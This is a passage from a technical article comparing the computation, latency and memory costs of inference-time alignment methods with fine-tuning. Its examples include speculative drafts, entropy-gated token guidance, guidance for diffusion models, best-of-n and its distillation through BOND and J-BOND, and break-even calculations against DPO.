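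If CARDS accepts a segment with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts per segment on average. At p = 0.25, it generates about four times as many tokens as plain decoding, the same as blockwise choice with K = 4. But blockwise choice generates its four continuations in parallel, while CARDS makes its attempts one after another, so the user waits about four times as long. CARDS does save computation on easy prompts, because it stops as soon as a segment passes. The published algorithm sets no limit on the number of attempts, so an unrealistic target could stall it. In the summarisation test by Rashid and colleagues, the call counts for CARDS imply segments of about nine tokens and roughly five attempts per accepted segment.

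Li and colleagues tested the segmentation with LLaMA 7B on the HH-RLHF dialogues. An ordinary reward model judged segments that ended at uncertain tokens more accurately than fixed-length segments, and almost as accurately as complete responses. They also report that CARDS takes about 70% less decoding time than earlier methods, although measurements by Xu and colleagues and by Rashid and colleagues conflict on whether it is faster than ARGS.

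### Drafts from a smaller model

A smaller language model can write the candidates more quickly. In Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, the small model drafts and the large one checks. The method handles reasoning problems one step at a time, where a step ends at a blank line:

1. The small model, π_S, writes n versions of the next step.
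2. A process reward model gives each version a score r.
3. The large model, π_B, reads each version and computes how likely it would have been to write it.
4. The program adjusts each reward to r̃ = r + (1/β) log(π_B/π_S).
5. It samples one version with probability proportional to exp(βr̃).
6. If the adjusted reward of that version reaches a threshold u, the program keeps the step. Otherwise the large model writes n versions itself, and the program samples one with probability proportional to exp(βr).

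Here β multiplies the reward, so a larger β means stronger guidance, the reverse of its role in the first section's target formula. The adjustment in step 4 is needed because the drafts come from the small model instead of the large one. Suppose two drafts have rewards of 0.8 and 0.7, and the large model is half as likely as the small one to write the first and twice as likely to write the second. With β = 10, the drafts' weights are in the ratio 0.5e to 2, so the program picks the first draft 40% of the time. Without the adjustment, it would pick the first draft 73% of the time.

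Geuter and colleagues prove that the corrected sampling approaches the large model's target distribution as n grows, but guaranteeing a given accuracy can take a very large number of drafts. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a permitted KL divergence of 0.1, the formula gives 61 drafts at β = 1 and about 209,000 at β = 5, even if the two models are identical. These numbers are for the worst case, and the theorem leaves out the threshold in step 6, which Geuter and colleagues added because it improved results.

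The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion, along with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. On five reasoning benchmarks, the method was more accurate than both sampling from the small model alone and reward-guided speculative decoding, an earlier method that accepts or rejects drafts by their reward without the correction. In some settings, it was also more accurate than the same kind of sampling from the large model. It reduced latency by up to 28%.

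That saving is in time rather than arithmetic, because the large model still processes every draft. For the smaller pair of models, drafting, checking and scoring take 31 billion FLOPs per candidate token, compared with 28 billion for generating and scoring with the large model alone. The method uses 11% more arithmetic even if the large model never rewrites a step, and 41% more if it rewrites three steps in ten.

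The method saves time because the large model reads a draft in one parallel pass instead of generating it token by token. A 1.5-billion-parameter model needs about a fifth of the memory traffic of a 7-billion-parameter one, so perfect drafts could in principle save far more than 28%. Rejected drafts, scoring and checking account for much of the difference. Geuter and colleagues note that their program checks drafts and scores them in sequence, although it could do both at once.

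Each model ran on its own GPU. Three GPUs running for 72% of the time use slightly more GPU time than two running for the full time, so an operator benefits only if shorter waits for users matter or other requests can use the GPUs when they are idle.

### Guiding only the uncertain tokens

Token-level guidance can also save computation by skipping the many steps where the language model gives one token nearly all the probability. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply guidance only where the entropy of the model's next-token distribution exceeds a threshold. At those steps, a token scorer evaluates the ten most likely tokens and the program reweights them as usual. At all other steps, the program samples from the frozen model without guidance.

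Hu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which steps to guide, including random choice, the first tokens of the response, and patterns in the model's attention. Entropy gave the best results most consistently. The best threshold was close to 1 nat for different models and tasks, so the choice between "No", "Perhaps" and "Yes" would just qualify for guidance. Harmful prompts produced more uncertainty than ordinary ones, so they led to more guidance at the same threshold.

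Response quality usually peaked when the program guided between 20% and 80% of the tokens. Guiding the rest didn't improve the responses further and sometimes made them worse. With about 20% of tokens guided, the method generally matched best-of-8 using, according to Hu and colleagues, a quarter of the computation.

Their estimate counts the scorer's work only at guided steps. A causal scorer with a cache also has to process the tokens it skipped before it can judge the next candidates. If q is the share of guided tokens, the total, leaving out the prompt, is

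cost = 2T[P + R(1 − q + qk)]

With models of equal size, k = 10 and q = 0.2, guiding only some tokens takes 3.8 times the arithmetic of plain decoding, compared with 11 times for guiding every token. Best-of-8 takes 16 times the arithmetic of plain decoding if a model of the same size scores the responses. That is still about four times as much as guiding only some tokens, so the fourfold claim holds.

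The effect on waiting time should be larger. Guiding one token in five takes about 1.2 forward passes per token instead of two, because the scorer can process the skipped tokens together with the next candidates. A one-pass scorer would save the same time but hardly any arithmetic, since it already processes each token only once.

The comparison with best-of-8 probably favours selective guidance in two ways. Best-of-8 ranked its responses with the same token scorer as selective guidance, although best-of-n would normally use a full-response reward model. It also sampled from the 40 most likely tokens, while guidance used the 10 most likely. Sampling from more tokens gives best-of-n more variety, but it can also produce worse text from the base models in these tests.

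The scorer contributed much of the improvement. Hu and colleagues trained it so that its average prediction over all prefixes of a response equals the response's reward, instead of requiring every prediction to equal it. With guidance at every token, Qwen3-1.7B then reached a reward of 5.53 on 100 AlpacaEval prompts, compared with 3.13 under the usual loss, 1.81 without guidance and −9.57 with ARGS. The new loss doesn't determine the value of any single prefix, because predictions of 0 and 2 have the same average as 1 and 1. But when the researchers inserted irrelevant or repetitive text into the middle of responses, the new scorer gave that text clearly lower values, while the usual scorer's values hardly changed.

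Selective guidance can also improve each candidate in best-of-n, so that fewer candidates are enough. Hu and colleagues measured this on an NVIDIA H200 with 100 prompts at matched quality:

| Language model | Best-of-n, seconds | Best-of-n with selective guidance, seconds | Speedup | Peak memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.52 | 10.65 | 5.5 | 4.16 → 8.91 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.36 | 9.06 | 9.4 | 8.64 → 19.73 |
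| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.48 | 2.73 | 18.9 | 7.03 → 14.57 |

Memory roughly doubles because the GPU also has to hold the scorer. The speedups probably don't apply to best-of-n run in a single batch. Responses had at most 256 tokens, so 51 seconds is at least 200 milliseconds per token position, far too slow for a 3-billion-parameter model on this GPU. A large batch doesn't seem to explain the time, because the peak memory leaves room beyond the parameters for a few dozen caches at most, and a batch of that size should take little longer than one response.

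The program therefore most likely generated the candidates one after another, or in small groups. Hu and colleagues report a batch size of 1 for the test, which fits this explanation. If so, the timings show how much total work selective guidance saves. On an otherwise idle GPU that generates all the candidates together, plain best-of-n could be about as fast as selective guidance.

### Guidance for diffusion language models

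Diffusion language models start with a response of fixed length in which every token is hidden, then fill in the positions in any order. To guide them, a program can fill in the missing text provisionally, score it with a reward model and use the gradient of the score to adjust the next choice. This normally requires a forward and a backward pass through the reward model for every token. *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) found that such guidance took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long as unguided best-of-4 for 128-token responses on an NVIDIA A5000. Its method computes the guidance once for a group of up to eight positions. It still updates the language model's predictions after each new token, using a cheap approximation, and postpones any token whose prediction has become uncertain. This took 0.9 to 1.3 times as long as best-of-4. When the program reused the guidance but filled in several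 positions without updating the predictions, the reward fell below that of best-of-4. The full method scored 0.1 to 0.65 reward points above best-of-4, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 for the slow version. Both versions generated four guided responses and kept the best, so these differences measure what guidance adds to best-of-4.

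## When is it worth paying at every response instead of training the model once?

Every method described so far leaves the language model unchanged and uses extra computation for each response. A developer can instead fine-tune the model on the same preference pairs. Fine-tuning doesn't add parameters, so each response takes the same computation as plain decoding, and the only extra computation is the training run. Fine-tuning therefore becomes more attractive as the number of responses grows.

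### How many responses pay for a training run?

Suppose a developer has an 8-billion-parameter model and 100,000 preference pairs, with 500 tokens in each response. Leaving out the prompts, the pairs contain 100 million tokens. Training takes about 6P FLOPs per token, 2P for the forward pass and 4P for the backward pass. DPO also runs its reference model over every response, which adds 2P. One pass through the data therefore takes

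(6P + 2P) × 10⁸ = 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs

The table shows how many responses it takes for the extra computation at inference to equal this amount. The last column accounts for the training that the other methods also need. An 8-billion-parameter reward model or token scorer takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to train on the same pairs, so choosing it over DPO saves only 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in training.

| Method | Extra trillion FLOPs per response | Responses to equal the DPO run | Responses to equal the saving in training |
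|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 248 | 26,000 | 6,500 |
| One-pass scoring | 8 | 800,000 | 200,000 |

A service that writes 10,000 responses a day would pass 6,500 within a day and 200,000 in 20 days.

The figure of 200,000 is also the number of responses in the training data. DPO takes the same compute as training the scorer, plus one forward pass of the reference model over each training response. One-pass guidance adds one forward pass of the scorer for each new response. If the models are the same size and the responses are the same length, the two additions are equal once the model has written as many responses as it would have trained on.

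With a smaller scorer, one-pass guidance can generate considerably more responses before its total computation exceeds DPO's. The break-even point is 5.8 million responses with a 1-billion-parameter scorer. For a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter scorer, it is 7.4 million, compared with about 45,000 for best-of-16.

### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes that all the methods produce equally good responses and that the first training run succeeds. Developers often try several settings, which multiplies the compute used for training, although scorers and guidance strengths need tuning too. The preference labels cost the same either way.

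FLOPs also understate the GPU time guidance takes when few people use the machine. On the earlier comparison's GPU, which sustains 500 trillion FLOPs per second, the DPO run takes 3.6 hours. For a lone user, one-pass guidance adds 2.4 seconds to each response, which adds up to the same 3.6 hours after about 5,300 responses. Best-of-16 adds a third of a second per response and reaches that total after about 39,000. Best-of-16 therefore adds less GPU time than guidance here, even though it uses more FLOPs. The FLOP figures are a better guide for a busy server.

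Measured training compute varies even more. On all three of their datasets, Rashid and colleagues used more GPU time to train FaRMA, the one-pass scorer described earlier, than to train with DPO, which they ran with LoRA rather than full fine-tuning. On TL;DR, DPO took 150 minutes on one A40 GPU, while the scorer took 70 minutes on four. When the scorer takes more GPU time to train than DPO does, fine-tuning uses less total GPU time from the first response.

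Rashid (2026), in *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, a doctoral thesis, reports the opposite for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same dataset and a single A100:

| Training method | Minutes | Peak memory, GB |
|---|---|---|
| FaRMA scorer | 82 | 8 |
| DPO | 254 | 28 |
| PPO | 238 | 30 |

DPO's reference model increases the arithmetic by a factor of only 1.33, so most of the threefold difference in time must have another cause. The amount of data may be part of the cause. In the original experiments, FaRMA's scorer trained on 40,000 pairs and as many unfinished responses, while DPO trained on the whole dataset once. Across the two sources, DPO takes from a third to three times as much GPU time as training the scorer.

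The quality of the responses can matter more than the computation either approach requires. FaRMA and DPO got similar rewards in the earlier tests on summaries and dialogue, but they clearly differ in a mathematics test added in the thesis. Both methods were trained on the same pairs of mathematical solutions, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the language model. On GSM8K, accuracy was 43% without either method, 55% with DPO and 69% with FaRMA. On the harder MATH-500 benchmark, it was 29%, 37% and 43%. The test covers one small model and doesn't include reinforcement learning, the usual way to train models for mathematics, so it doesn't show that guidance beats training in general.

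### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

A developer who likes the results of best-of-n can also train the model to produce them with a single sample. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "training-time amortization" for improvements that require a separate offline process such as this.

The simplest way to train the model is to generate n responses to each of many prompts, keep the best response to each, and fine-tune on those. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) found that this improved the original model only marginally, and they describe it as data-inefficient. Their alternative also uses the worst response to each prompt, as a contrast to the best.

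*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the exact distribution that best-of-n produces. As shown earlier, best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by n × u^(n−1), where u is the fraction of the model's responses that score lower. Maximizing the usual objective, reward minus β times KL divergence, gives the same distribution if the reward is ln u and β is 1/(n − 1). A response at the 99th percentile then has a reward of −0.01, one at the median −0.69 and one at the first percentile −4.6. Under best-of-n, avoiding bad responses therefore matters much more than turning good ones into excellent ones.

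The new model should match the best-of-n distribution, but KL divergence, which measures the mismatch, depends on which distribution comes first. One order penalises the model for missing responses that best-of-n would return, and can make it spread probability over too many responses. The other penalises responses that best-of-n would rarely return, and can make the model repeat a few safe ones. BOND minimises a weighted average of the two divergences. In a test on news summaries with n = 8, equal weights brought the model close to best-of-n by either measure.

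A large n would make each training step expensive, so BOND uses the fact that selection can take place in rounds, as in a knockout tournament. Best-of-2 applied to the output of best-of-2 is best-of-4, and four rounds give best-of-16. The practical version, J-BOND, keeps a slowly changing copy of the model, called the anchor, and trains the model towards the anchor's best-of-2. For each prompt, one step goes as follows:

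1. Sample one response from the model and two from the anchor, and score all three.
2. Raise the model's probability of writing the better anchor response.
3. Give the model's own response a reward of −ln 16 if it scored lower than both anchor responses and 0 otherwise. Adjust the model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the anchor.
4. Move the anchor's parameters a small part of the way towards the model's, for example 2%.

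A median response loses to both anchor responses one time in four, so the value −ln 16 gives it the correct average reward of −ln 16 / 4 = ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

With Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, J-BOND balanced reward against KL divergence better than an ordinary reinforcement-learning method did at any of the four settings tested. The developer doesn't have to choose n in advance, but the anchor keeps moving, so the effective n grows for as long as training continues. The developer still has to stop training before the model starts to exploit flaws in the reward model.

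Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, use only the second order of comparison and train with PPO. They tested their method on a GPT-2 model that wrote positive film reviews, and compared it with DPO, ordinary PPO and BoNBoN at many settings. Their method produced half of the models that no other fine-tuned model beat on both quality and KL divergence, whether they measured quality by average reward or by win rate. Best-of-n still did better than any of the fine-tuned models.

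Training a model to imitate best-of-n takes more computation than DPO, because the model has to generate new responses throughout training. If the model and reward model each have 8 billion parameters and responses are 500 tokens long, a J-BOND step takes about 104 trillion FLOPs per prompt. Training for 5,000 steps (an invented number) with 128 prompts each would take 6.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about ten times the DPO run. Compared with sampling once per prompt, best-of-16 would use that much extra computation after returning about 270,000 responses. J-BOND and best-of-16 need the same reward model, so its training doesn't affect the comparison.

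### Preferences that change and models too large to train

As Rashid and colleagues point out, a change in the preference data requires a new round of fine-tuning. But it also requires a new scorer, so the break-even of 200,000 responses applies to each version separately. A developer who revises the preferences every month and generates 50,000 responses between revisions will use less computation with guidance than with fine-tuning.

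Guidance has a clearer advantage when users want different balances of the same few qualities. With GenARM or the shared scorers described earlier, the developer trains once and each user sets the weights, whereas fine-tuning would need a separate model for each balance. Best-of-n can also accommodate different balances by ranking the same candidates with differently weighted rewards. If each user has entirely personal preferences, guidance needs a scorer for every user and loses much of this advantage.

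A model can be too large to fine-tune on the available hardware. Full training with Adam, the usual optimiser, needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs 1.1 TB, or fourteen 80 GB GPUs, not counting memory for the training text or DPO's reference model. A 7-billion-parameter scorer needs 112 GB, which fits on two. Xu and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter scorers to guide Alpaca-65B, but could not compare the results with a fine-tuned model of that size because they lacked the resources to train one. LoRA needs less memory because the parameters it leaves unchanged take only about two bytes each, but that is still 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model.

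### Access, vocabulary and memory

Best-of-n requires only finished text, so a customer can use it with a model sold through an API, but pays for n responses. Fine-tuning requires the model's parameters or a provider that offers training as a service. Token-level guidance requires next-token probabilities and a way to choose the next token, so it can't be used with an API that returns only text. If the API returns probabilities, a customer could in principle request one token at a time, but with a delay of 100 milliseconds per request, a 500-token response would take at least 50 seconds.

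If the operator changes language models, a full-response reward model can rank the new model's responses immediately because it takes text as input. A one-pass scorer works with the new model only if the two share a vocabulary, and improvements from fine-tuning the old model don't carry over without more training.

The scorer takes up memory that could hold more users' responses. On an 80 GB card, an 8-billion-parameter model leaves 64 GB for caches, enough for about 700 responses of 700 tokens each, counting the prompt. A scorer of the same size reduces the free memory to 48 GB and needs its own cache for each response, so only about 260 fit. With best-of-n, the reward model can run on another machine, because it isn't needed until the candidates are complete.

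### What serving software allows

A fine-tuned model runs in ordinary serving software without changes. Best-of-n needs little more, since an application can request n responses and send them to a reward model. Token-level guidance has to act inside the serving software, between the language model's forward pass and the choice of a token.

vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, provides a place for this called a logits processor. (Logits are a model's raw scores, before conversion to probabilities.) At every step, the processor receives a table with a row for each request and a column for each token in the vocabulary, and it can change any row. One-pass scoring fits this well, because the scorer's output has the same form.

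Running a second language model inside a custom vLLM processor is harder. The operator has to load the processor when the server starts, and vLLM can't accept a new one with each request, according to NVIDIA's documentation for its Dynamo serving framework. The rows in the batch also change order from step to step, and one request can have several rows if vLLM uses speculative decoding, in which the model checks several drafted tokens together. A scorer with a cache must track which rows belong to which request, or it will score the wrong text. The interface may also still change, according to vLLM's guide to custom processors.

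Other serving programs also restrict custom processors. SGLang accepts them only if the operator enables them at startup, according to NVIDIA's *Logits Processing*. NVIDIA limits Dynamo's processors to a batch size of one in TensorRT-LLM, its own serving program. That may be acceptable for an experiment, but a busy service would lose the throughput it gets from batching.

### Very long reasoning

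A reasoning model may write 32,000 tokens instead of 500, which multiplies the extra computation per response by at least 64. If the DPO run on 500-token responses also improved these long ones, best-of-16 would use as much extra computation as the entire run after about 400 responses, and one-pass guidance after 12,500. But training on short responses may not help with long reasoning. If the training responses are also 32,000 tokens long, training computation rises by about the same factor, and the break-even points return to roughly 26,000 responses for best-of-16 and 800,000 for one-pass guidance.

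It is less clear how well guidance works at this length. Xu and colleagues leave reasoning tasks to future work, and their timings are for 128 tokens. The mathematics results in Rashid's thesis are encouraging, but they come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that isn't designed for very long reasoning. Scoring errors are also more likely to accumulate in longer responses. Best-of-n avoids this accumulation but is constrained by the memory limit described earlier.

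### Documented use

The best-documented practical use of best-of-n is in training. Meta used it to select responses for fine-tuning Llama 2. Sessa and colleagues report that Google used J-BOND to fine-tune Gemma 1.1 at 2 and 7 billion parameters, RecurrentGemma at 2 and 9 billion, and CodeGemma 1.1. People who run these Gemma models get some of the benefit of best-of-n from a single response.

There is much less public evidence that companies run best-of-n for each user request. Sessa and colleagues write that people often use it in practice, but they cite research papers rather than products. The evidence for GenARM and FaRMA also comes from research experiments. Serving software supports logits processors, which shows that some operators want to change token scores, but they may do so for simpler purposes, such as banning certain words or enforcing a format. Published work therefore doesn't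 establish how widely either method is used at inference.
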